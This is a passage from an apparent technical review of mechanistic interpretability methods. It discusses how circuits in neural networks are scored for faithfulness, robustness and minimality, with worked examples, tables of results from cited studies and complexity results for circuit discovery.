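"Nothing" means the model with every neuron's activation replaced by its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure, for which higher is better. If the lead is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing, 4.8 with only the circuit and 1.2 without it, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95 and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

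About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, so the circuit is close to sufficient for the behaviour and, as a whole, necessary for it. When Arora and colleagues scored neurons with integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but switching to RelP closed the gap. In the task of naming the capital of a city's state, they also found neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering these neurons.

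RelP has no transcoder error here, because the nodes are parts of the original model. But it still calculates its scores on a simplified copy, with attention, normalisation and part of each neuron's response frozen. Llama's neurons use the function x × σ(x), where σ is the logistic function, and RelP holds σ(x) at its value from the original run. For x = 2, the output is 1.76. If x falls to −2, the simplified copy gives −1.76, but the true value is −0.24.

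Arora and colleagues reduce the risk by evaluating the finished circuits on the original model. A badly scored neuron can still make a circuit larger than necessary or less faithful, but this should show up in the evaluation. The evaluation doesn't fix the problem with attention, because the circuits contain only MLP neurons and the attention heads apparently keep running as usual during the test. The 200 neurons are therefore sufficient only in combination with the model's attention, which the circuit doesn't explain.

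### How readable are neurons?

Tracing through neurons avoids the question of whether the graph describes the model, but raises the question of whether people can understand the graph. Researchers at Goodfire are optimistic that they can. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. This is a rough figure from preliminary audits, and it depends on what counts as one job.

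*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of these neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages in which a neuron was active from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

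Tigges and colleagues also switched neurons off and substituted activations predicted from the descriptions. The predicted activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The test is demanding because a description has to capture what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. However, the test covers only the neuron's strong activations.

The finding that few neurons matter on each token may not carry over to other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

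| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left one block of neurons untouched, the one that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8 per cent. This is a first post by a little-known group, but the measurement is simple and the trend has the same direction in all four families.

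These numbers are far larger than the 235 features per token in Haiku's transcoder. The comparison is skewed in the transcoder's favour, because the transcoder leaves much of the computation in error nodes, whereas the neurons have to preserve almost all of the model's performance on ordinary text. A circuit for one narrow behaviour needs far fewer neurons, as the subject-verb result shows. But explaining most of what a large model does on a token will still require dealing with a very large number of neurons, however clear each one is.

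*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly answers the worry that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't include the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

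In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than keyword search.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A researcher who traces a fact through neurons may therefore understand what each node represents and still find that removing any one of them doesn't change the model's answer.

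## What should an explanation be robust to?

Arora and colleagues found their 200-neuron circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and then checked it on 40 new pairs. This tested whether the circuit still matched the model on other sentences of the same kind, but not whether a search on a different 300 pairs would have found the same neurons. Researchers use "robustness" and "stability" for both properties. Here, an explanation is perturbation-robust if it stays faithful across a stated range of changes, and a method is stable if it finds nearly the same components when its input or data changes slightly.

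### Either property without the other

A search on the OR gate may keep A on one run and B on the next. Each answer is perturbation-robust, because either input alone guarantees the output, but the method is unstable. A method that always returns a model's first ten neurons is perfectly stable but almost never faithful.

Real searches can also find similar circuits each time, even though those circuits often give different answers from the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits on 100 resampled versions of a dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For subject-verb agreement in two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, the average overlap was fairly high, at 0.66 and 0.69, but the circuits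 gave a different answer from the model on 80 and 75 per cent of prompts.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) turns circuits of features into vectors that change a model's behaviour, and it found the opposite. Two different draws of examples gave circuits for sycophancy with an overlap of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount. Each vector averages over many features, so the exact choice of features matters little.

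Méloux and colleagues also report circuits that look equally faithful but share few components. On a task about completing a year, six of the seven search settings they tried in one Llama model gave circuits that disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of prompts. One of these circuits had an overlap of 0.086 with the reference circuit. But the five that used the same patching method also had the same KL divergence to two digits, although they ranged from 10 to 23 connections. Their scores may match because circuits this small hardly affect the output, in which case the match isn't evidence that they are equally faithful.

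A component can also recur across prompts without mattering much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and collected the components that appeared in at least half of them. This shared set typically covered 89 per cent of a prompt's circuit when the components were attention heads and MLPs, but only 4 per cent when they were neurons. Yet removing the shared neurons generally did more damage than removing the shared heads and MLPs, when each was measured against removing random components of the same kind. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and MLPs kept recurring, but removing them did little more harm than removing random ones.

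Circuit searches can give stable results, though. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a search three times with different random seeds and different sentences. The circuits were equally faithful, and their overlap was between 0.8 and 1.0.

### Five things that can vary

| What varies | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the prompt | the circuit matches the model on rewordings like those tested | other ways of posing the task |
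| The input, anywhere in a continuous region | no input in the region makes the circuit and model differ by more than the tolerance | every input outside the region |
| The values patched into excluded components | the match doesn't depend on one particular choice of values | whether the output needs something that is the same for all the values tried |
| The combination of components removed | the excluded components are dispensable separately as well as together | whether the remaining components are necessary |
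| The data used for the search | the choice of components isn't an accident of the sample | whether those components explain anything |

The first four rows describe tests of a finished explanation, and Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial removals are an example of the fourth. A researcher can also test the method that produced the explanation by rewording the prompt and repeating the whole search. Yu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on WASD. They measured precision by keeping the rule fixed and altering the prompt, and instability by comparing the rules from two searches.

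### Rewording the prompt

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the content words in sentences from the indirect-object task. The correct name's average lead fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.47 logits, and the effect of restoring one important name mover head barely changed (1.07 against 1.02). This supports the claim that the head has the same function whatever the sentences are about.

Circuits differ even when only the sample changes, so a researcher who repeats the search on reworded prompts needs to know how much difference resampling alone makes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both. On one task, circuits from the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 75 per cent, circuits from two halves of the same data by 65 to 70 per cent, and random circuits by less than 5 per cent. Rewording the instruction therefore changed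 the circuit no more than resampling did. When the researchers also renamed the labels in the prompt, the overlap in one case was only 39 to 56 per cent, depending on the size of the circuit.

When the wording changes more, the model can use entirely different components. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no components. In one case, patching a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular verbs in another sentence.

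Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be expressed in endless templates. Their own result gives a little more reason for hope, since if many templates share two circuits, the number of circuits need not be endless too. However, a researcher can't know in advance how many groups of templates there are.

### Guarantees over a continuous region

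Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit stays faithful throughout a region, instead of sampling inputs. They define two kinds of guarantee. In both, f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, α is the set of values patched into everything outside the circuit, and δ is the tolerance.

A circuit is *input-robust* if it matches the network on every input z near x, with α fixed:

for every z within ε of x: |f_C(z | outside = α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

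A circuit is *patching-robust* if it matches the network on x itself for every α that the excluded components can take on inputs in a region Z:

for every such α: |f_C(x | outside = α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ

In their experiments, x is an image and "within ε" means no pixel value changes by more than ε. An input-robust circuit only has to keep agreeing with the network, so its answer can change if the network's does.

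Suppose a network computes max(x, 0) + 10 × max(x − 1, 0), using one neuron for each term. The circuit keeps the first neuron and sets the other to zero. At x = 1, the network and the circuit both output 1, so they match exactly if we test only that input. At x = 1.1, the network outputs 2.1 and the circuit outputs 1.1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the circuit is input-robust around x = 1 for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.1.

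If we add a third neuron that always contributes 5 and leave it out of the circuit too, the circuit is no longer input-robust, because setting that neuron to zero lowers the output by 5. But the circuit is still patching-robust for ε = 0.05, because the neuron's patched value is always 5. Patching-robustness therefore shows only that the way the excluded components vary across the region doesn't matter, not that the output could do without them.

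### How a verifier checks two networks at once

A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's outputs for every input in a region. Most verifiers work on one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ.

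Bounding the two outputs separately would not be enough. If each ranges from 3 to 8 over the region, these bounds allow a difference of up to 5, even if the outputs are identical on every input.

The patching test joins the circuit and the full network differently, giving the circuit the fixed image x and the full network a second image z from anywhere in the region. The combined network copies the activations z produces into the excluded parts of the circuit, so the verifier checks only combinations of values that some real input could produce.

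The ordinary and certified searches both start from the whole network and try to remove one component at a time. The ordinary search accepts a removal if the circuit still matches the network on a batch of three images, while the certified search accepts it only if the verifier proves a match throughout the region.

The first comparison tests input-robustness, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The networks classify photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each size is the average number of neurons or image filters in a circuit.

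| Network (components) | Ordinary: size | Ordinary: robust | Ordinary: time | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (72) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (34) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (48) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (8) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

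The second comparison tests patching-robustness. The ordinary searches patch in either zeros or averages, and take at most 0.3 seconds.

| Network | Zeros: size | Zeros: robust | Averages: size | Averages: robust | Certified: size | Certified: robust | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 100% | 715 s |
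| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 100% | 176 s |

The certified circuits score 100 per cent by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't approve. The small number of extra components needed for robustness is more informative. For input-robustness, the certified circuits are between 2 and 26 per cent larger than the ordinary ones. On MNIST, they include about four neurons missing from the ordinary circuits and omit about one that the ordinary circuits contain, so the ordinary search errs mostly by leaving neurons out.

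The ordinary circuits score low, but a single bad input anywhere in the region makes a circuit count as non-robust, so a circuit that fails could still match the network on nearly all of the region. The ordinary search also never uses altered images. A search that tried a few hundred random alterations of each image might do much better with a small fraction of the verifier's compute, but Hadad and colleagues don't report one.

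They also leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time while checking an ordinary circuit. These were at most 5 per cent of cases in the first comparison, but 31 per cent for CIFAR-10 in the second.

Even for these small vision networks, certifying one patching-robust circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes. Language models are larger, and it is also less clear which continuous region would be worth certifying, because a point between the vectors for two words usually corresponds to no text, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image.

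### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers were concerned about patched values before these guarantees existed. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-evaluated Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task, which had preserved 87 per cent of the model's lead for the right name. Scores were much higher when they ablated individual connections outside the circuit instead of whole components. Scores were lower when they patched in values from other prompts instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. The version that best represents the original hypothesis ablates connections at specific positions, and its median score was well above 100 per cent.

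Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2 on the same prompts. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent of the model's lead. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so the correct circuit should have been clear. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about each character's position. Setting its value to zero destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. But patching in its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the circuit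 can leave the connection out.

Earlier researchers had found three search methods imperfect on this model because the methods used the second kind of ablation while the answer key used the first. With a matching answer key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until someone also specifies the ablation.

Some ablations are better than others. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, say that replacing a value can harm a model in two ways: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, for example by making the model treat the prompt as a different one. To reduce spoofing, they replace each component with the constant that does the least damage on average. On the indirect-object task, for the median component, this did 11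 per cent as much damage as using zeros, 33 per cent as much as using averages and 18 per cent as much as using values from random prompts. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the usual ablations therefore came from spoofing.

A circuit can fail patching-robustness in two ways. If it does badly even when the excluded components are set to the best constants, it is missing information that the model uses. If it does well with those constants and fails only with the worst values, it may contain all the necessary information but let in misleading signals from the excluded components. Someone who wants to know how the model computes an answer may accept the second kind of failure, but someone who plans to edit the excluded components can't.

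### How much circuits vary with the data

Methods for finding circuits usually average each connection's score over many prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured how much these scores vary from prompt to prompt by patching every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt of the indirect-object task. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

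They then changed the data and repeated the search. Not every change was tested on every task, so this table averages their results over the five combinations of model and task that had all three:

| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.43 | 38% |
| Generating new prompts | 0.75 | 16% |
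| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues take the first row as evidence that circuits from a single dataset are unreliable, but it may overstate how much resampling alone matters. Resampling only repeats some prompts and drops others, so it should be the mildest of the three changes. It's hard to see why it would raise disagreement in one Llama model from 15 to 66 per cent on the indirect-object task, unless the starting dataset also differs from the new ones in size or content.

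Wu and colleagues show that some of the variation comes from the scoring method. Integrated gradients multiplies a component's total change by the average gradient. Their alternative, based on a measure called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 while the gradient is 3, and from 1 to 4 while the gradient is 1. The output changes by 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, which is the conductance. With one gradient reading per step, integrated gradients gives 4 × (3 + 1)/2 = 8. Across repeated samples of 1,000 sentences, circuits chosen by conductance overlapped with each other at least as much as those chosen by integrated gradients, and often more. The two methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

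Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the circuit's score reached tens of thousands of per cent. Some of these extreme scores arise because the score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it becomes very large when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit scores 2,100 per cent, although the two differ by only 0.2. Reporting the difference instead avoids this problem. However, scores also varied widely among the middle half of prompts, where a near-zero model effect is less likely to be the cause.

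### Choosing a range

A very narrow range makes a test too easy. If the region for patched values shrinks to the input itself, the excluded components keep their original values and even an empty circuit passes. In one run, Hadad and colleagues' search did remove every component. A very wide range can make the test uninformative in the other direction, because the circuit has to include almost everything:

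| Largest pixel change (MNIST) | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Size of certified circuit, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46% | 14.5 |
| 0.009 | 25% | 15.8 |
| 0.010 | 19% | 15.8 |
| 0.050 | 0% | 28.8 |

Results for several ranges are more useful than a result for one. Here, the circuit hardly grows between 0.009 and 0.010, so the choice between them matters little. By 0.050 it has nearly doubled in size and is no longer a small part of the network.

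It also helps to check what the full model does across the range of prompts before testing any circuit. Rewording "The Colosseum is in" as "You can find the Colosseum in" doesn't change the behaviour if the model still answers "Rome". Adding prompts about the Louvre changes what is being explained. A circuit that has to match the model on prompts about both landmarks must track which one is mentioned, so it explains how the model locates landmarks in general. A rule that has to keep the original answer, as in WASD, must instead make the model answer "Rome" even when the prompt mentions the Louvre. Both tests are valid, but neither gives an explanation of just the original output.

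If an explanation fails partway across a range, the model may have switched to another mechanism. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) uses "stability" to mean a model's tendency to use the same circuit across versions of a task. Sun split addition problems for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into 64 types, by the number of digits in each number, then ranked the model's connections by importance on each type and compared the rankings. The types formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first fell into a different group from problems with the longer number second, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A single small circuit for all 64 types would probably be unfaithful on some of them, and a search that returned different circuits for different groups could describe the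 model correctly.

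## What makes an explanation minimal?

The certified MNIST circuits grew when the researchers allowed larger changes to each pixel, because smaller circuits failed the stricter test. A circuit is therefore minimal only relative to a test of faithfulness, so calling it minimal means little without specifying the test.

It also matters which removals the researchers tried. Hadad and colleagues define four grades of minimality for a circuit that passes its test:

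- *quasi-minimal*: at least one component is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit fails without it
- *locally minimal*: every component is a breaking point
- *subset-minimal*: no smaller circuit inside this one passes, however many components the researcher removes at once
- *cardinally minimal*: no circuit anywhere in the network passes with fewer components

Each grade implies the ones above it in the list.

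### Six components and an XOR

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components by XOR (written ⊕), so it outputs 1 when an odd number of them equal 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network therefore outputs x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs when the other components are absent.

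| Circuit | Output after removing one component | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | cardinally minimal |
| v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ without v₂; x₁ without v₄ | subset-minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | 0 without v₁; x₁ ⊕ x₂ without v₂ or v₃ | locally minimal |
| v₁ to v₅ | 0 without v₁; x₁ ⊕ x₂ without v₂ or v₃; x₁ without v₄ or v₅ | locally minimal |
| all six | still x₂ without v₆; fails without any other | quasi-minimal |

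The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ isn't subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which passes alone. Hadad and colleagues classify the five-component circuit as only quasi-minimal because some of its components can be removed in pairs. But removing any single component breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal by their own definition. The full network is a correct example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

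### When removing one component at a time works

The usual greedy search tries to remove each component once. On the XOR network, it removes v₆ and keeps the other five components, whatever order it tries them in. Running the search again removes nothing more, so the final circuit is five times as large as necessary.

The search fails here because the test isn't monotonic. A test is monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. In the XOR network, v₁ passes alone, but v₁ and v₂ together output x₁ ⊕ x₂ and fail.

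With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the search returned a circuit C that contained a smaller passing circuit C′. Then C has a component that isn't in C′. When the search tried removing that component, all of C′ was still present, so by monotonicity the remaining circuit would have passed and the search would have removed the component. But the component is still in C, so C′ can't exist.

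Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under three conditions:

1. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time. It has to match the network on every input in a region, whatever values the excluded components take from a region of their own.
2. The region that supplies the patched values must include the region of inputs.
3. If some components can take certain values on one input, and other components can take certain values on another, a single input must exist that produces all of those values together.

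When a researcher adds a component to the circuit, the component computes its own value instead of receiving a patched one. Under these conditions, the test has already covered that value in combination with all the others.

The third condition is very demanding. Another network from the same paper outputs v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where all three components equal x for any x from 0 to 1. If the circuit is v₃ alone and the other two components take their values from a different input z, the output is z − z + x = x, so the circuit passes. Adding v₁ to the circuit changes the output to x − z + x, which is 2 instead of 1 when x = 1 and z = 0, so the larger circuit fails. The third condition doesn't hold because v₁ and v₂ are always equal, so no input makes one of them 1 and the other 0. In a deep network, later components compute their values from earlier ones, so few such networks can meet the condition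 exactly.

Another way to get monotonicity is to build it into the test. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by requiring every set that contains the circuit to be sufficient too. In the XOR network, only the full network and the circuit of v₁ to v₅ pass this stricter test. The smallest circuit therefore has five components, compared with one under the original test, and the greedy search happens to find it.

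### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may still be much larger than the smallest one in the network. To find out how much larger, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components such that any circuit that leaves out the whole group fails. Blocking sets are easy to recognise when the test is monotonic, because if the full network fails without the group, every smaller circuit without it fails too.

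Every passing circuit must therefore contain at least one member of every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set of components with this property, called a minimum hitting set, is a cardinally minimal circuit.

Suppose a network computes min(A + B, 1) + D, and all three components equal 1, so the output is 2. Removing D changes the output, so D is a blocking set by itself. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the output, but removing both does, so A and B together form another blocking set. A circuit that preserves the output must therefore include D and at least one of A and B. A and D alone still give an output of 2, so the smallest such circuit has two components.

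Finding only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower bound on circuit size. In this example, testing single components shows only that D is needed, so the bound is one. Testing pairs raises it to two. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three components in their vision networks. No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, as the theory requires, and some matched it, which proves they were as small as possible.

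Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, v₁ passes on its own, but removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network breaks it. The method would therefore list five blocking sets with one member each, giving a lower bound of five components for every circuit. Since those five components pass together, the method would wrongly return them as the smallest circuit.

The methods also differ greatly in how many tests they need. The table gives the number for each method on a network of 72 components, the size of the CIFAR-10 network. The binary search puts the components in a fixed order and looks for a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit.

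| Search | Tests, at most | Guarantee with any test | Guarantee with a monotonic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 7 | quasi-minimal | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | 72 | the circuit passes | subset-minimal |
| Greedy passes until nothing changes | 2,628 | locally minimal | subset-minimal |
| Blocking sets of up to three | 62,268 | none | lower bound on size |

For one greedy pass, Hadad and colleagues prove only that the search visits a quasi-minimal circuit, and the circuit it returns may not be quasi-minimal.

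### What WASD and attribution graphs guarantee

Yu and colleagues define WASD's goal as finding the rule that reaches the required precision with the fewest features, which is cardinal minimality. The algorithm guarantees much less, because it ends with one round of removing features one at a time.

For example, suppose the search has collected features 1, 2 and 3, which together have a precision of 0.95. Without feature 1 the precision is 0.85, so feature 1 stays. Without feature 2 it is 0.92, so the search drops feature 2. Feature 1 alone has a precision of 0.60, so feature 3 stays, and the search returns features 1 and 3. But feature 3 alone might reach 0.91. In that case the returned rule isn't even locally minimal, and the search misses this because it never tries removing feature 1 again.

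This can happen only if the test isn't monotonic. In the example, feature 3 passes alone but fails together with feature 2. Holding more of the graph's top features on SST-2 lowered precision, which gives some reason to expect this in practice. That evidence is only suggestive, because each group size had its own multiplier.

WASD's rules are so small that checking them more thoroughly would take little compute. A rule with three features contains only six smaller non-empty rules, and testing them all would show whether the original is subset-minimal. A rule with one feature is already cardinally minimal, because the final step has confirmed that holding nothing isn't enough. The average on SST-2 was 1.53 features, so if no rule was empty, at least 47 per cent of the rules had exactly one. Showing that a rule with two features is the smallest possible would require testing every candidate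 feature alone. Minimality here is always relative to the sampled prompts and the forced values that WASD assigns.

Keeping the top-scoring nodes of an attribution graph doesn't guarantee any grade of minimality, because every grade requires the set to pass a test and ranking doesn't test the set. For example, the network 3 × min(A + B, 1) + D outputs 4 when all components are again at 1. An attribution method that divides this total fairly gives A and B 1.5 each and D 1. Keeping only the top two nodes, A and B, gives an output of 3. Keeping all three gives 4, but either A or B could be removed without changing the output. The smallest sufficient sets are A with D and B with D, and no score cut-off selects either, because any cut-off low enough to include D also includes both A and B.

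A researcher can do slightly better by adding nodes in order of score and stopping as soon as the set passes. The last node added is then a breaking point, so the set is quasi-minimal. The highest-scoring nodes form the smallest set in one special case, where positive contributions add up and the set passes when their total reaches some level.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Better search methods can give only limited help. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove results about finding circuits of neurons in multi-layer perceptrons. They remove a neuron by setting it to zero.

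Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to work on one input. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. There is also no efficient algorithm that guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, unless P = NP.

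Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for one input, by contrast, takes only polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference in difficulty explains some mixed results in practice. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these can contain many superfluous parts. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

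These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They suggest translating the single-input problem into a form that existing solvers can use, since these solvers often handle NP-complete problems well in practice.

Researchers can rarely prove that a circuit is minimal, so they should state how they arrived at its size. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in models based on the wiring of real nervous systems, for example, describes its circuit sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal".

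### Testing six published circuits

Even when nobody can prove that a circuit is minimal, it may be possible to show that it isn't. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed a statistical test for unnecessary connections. They remove one connection from the circuit and measure the average change in its score on the task:

δ(e, C) = average of | score of C − score of C without e |

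A small change after removing a connection could be noise, so the test first measures how much change unimportant connections cause. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections and measures the effect, then repeats this for 1,000 to 10,000 random connections. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect doesn't exceed 90 per cent of these reference effects. A circuit fails the test if it contains even one unnecessary connection.

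| Task | Model | Minimality test | Connections removable with little loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | compiled from a program | pass | – |
| Reversing a sequence | compiled from a program | pass | – |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | 2-layer, attention only | pass | – |
| Next variable name in a Python docstring | 4-layer, attention only | unclear | a few |
| A later year than the one given | GPT-2 small | fail | about 50% |
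| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | about 20% |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, the docstring circuit passed. According to an appendix, only the induction circuit and the two compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections were significant.

The test treats a circuit as minimal unless there is evidence against it, so a circuit may pass only because the evidence was too weak. The test removes one connection at a time from the intact circuit, so it is a statistical test of local minimality. In the XOR network, the circuit of v₁ to v₅ would probably pass.

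Shi and colleagues also removed connections cumulatively, starting with the least important, to get the figures in the last column. The faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit rose and fell as they removed more connections, which they suggest is due to complex mechanisms such as the heads that work against the right answer. These changes show that faithfulness isn't monotonic in a real language model, so a greedy search there isn't guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit.

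The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections, so the failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary.

### What to count

The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads, but the version that Shi and colleagues tested has more than 900 connections. Which of two circuits is smaller can depend on whether we count components or connections. If two components each feed into the same three others, the circuit has five components and six connections. A chain of six components has only five connections.

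Counting connections seems better for studying how information flows, because it penalises a circuit that includes a few heads and everything that feeds into them. Counting parts is simpler when the explanation is a list of features to hold or remove.

Either count depends on how a researcher divides up the network. Hadad and colleagues count neurons in one network and whole image filters in others, so their circuit sizes aren't comparable across networks. A researcher could even treat the entire model as a single component and always get a circuit of size one. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by asking that the components be simple as well as few per input.

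Description length combines these aims by measuring how much information it takes to write the explanation down. Naming 3 features out of 10 million takes about 67 bits, because there are about 1.7 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them. Naming 6 neurons out of 1,000 takes about 50 bits, so the explanation with fewer parts takes more bits to name. A full description would also include each feature's encoder and decoder vectors and, for WASD, the value at which to hold it. Bushnaq and colleagues think interpretability requires a minimum description length, but ask what kind of description it should apply to. A list of weights and an account a person can follow may have very different lengths.

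### Small circuits and redundant mechanisms

The most serious objection to seeking the smallest sufficient circuit is that it can leave out mechanisms the model uses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* illustrates this with a small network. A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the network adds the two gates' outputs. When all four inputs are on, the output is 2. The network has six connections, but five are enough to output 2, because the OR gate needs only one of its inputs. A search for the smallest circuit therefore discards either A₃ or A₄, although both are active and have the same effect on the gate.

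This kind of redundancy also occurs in larger models. Makou and colleagues cite research on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 which found several pathways writing the answer in parallel. A smallest circuit could include one of them and omit the rest, just as the simpler indirect-object circuit left out the backup heads.

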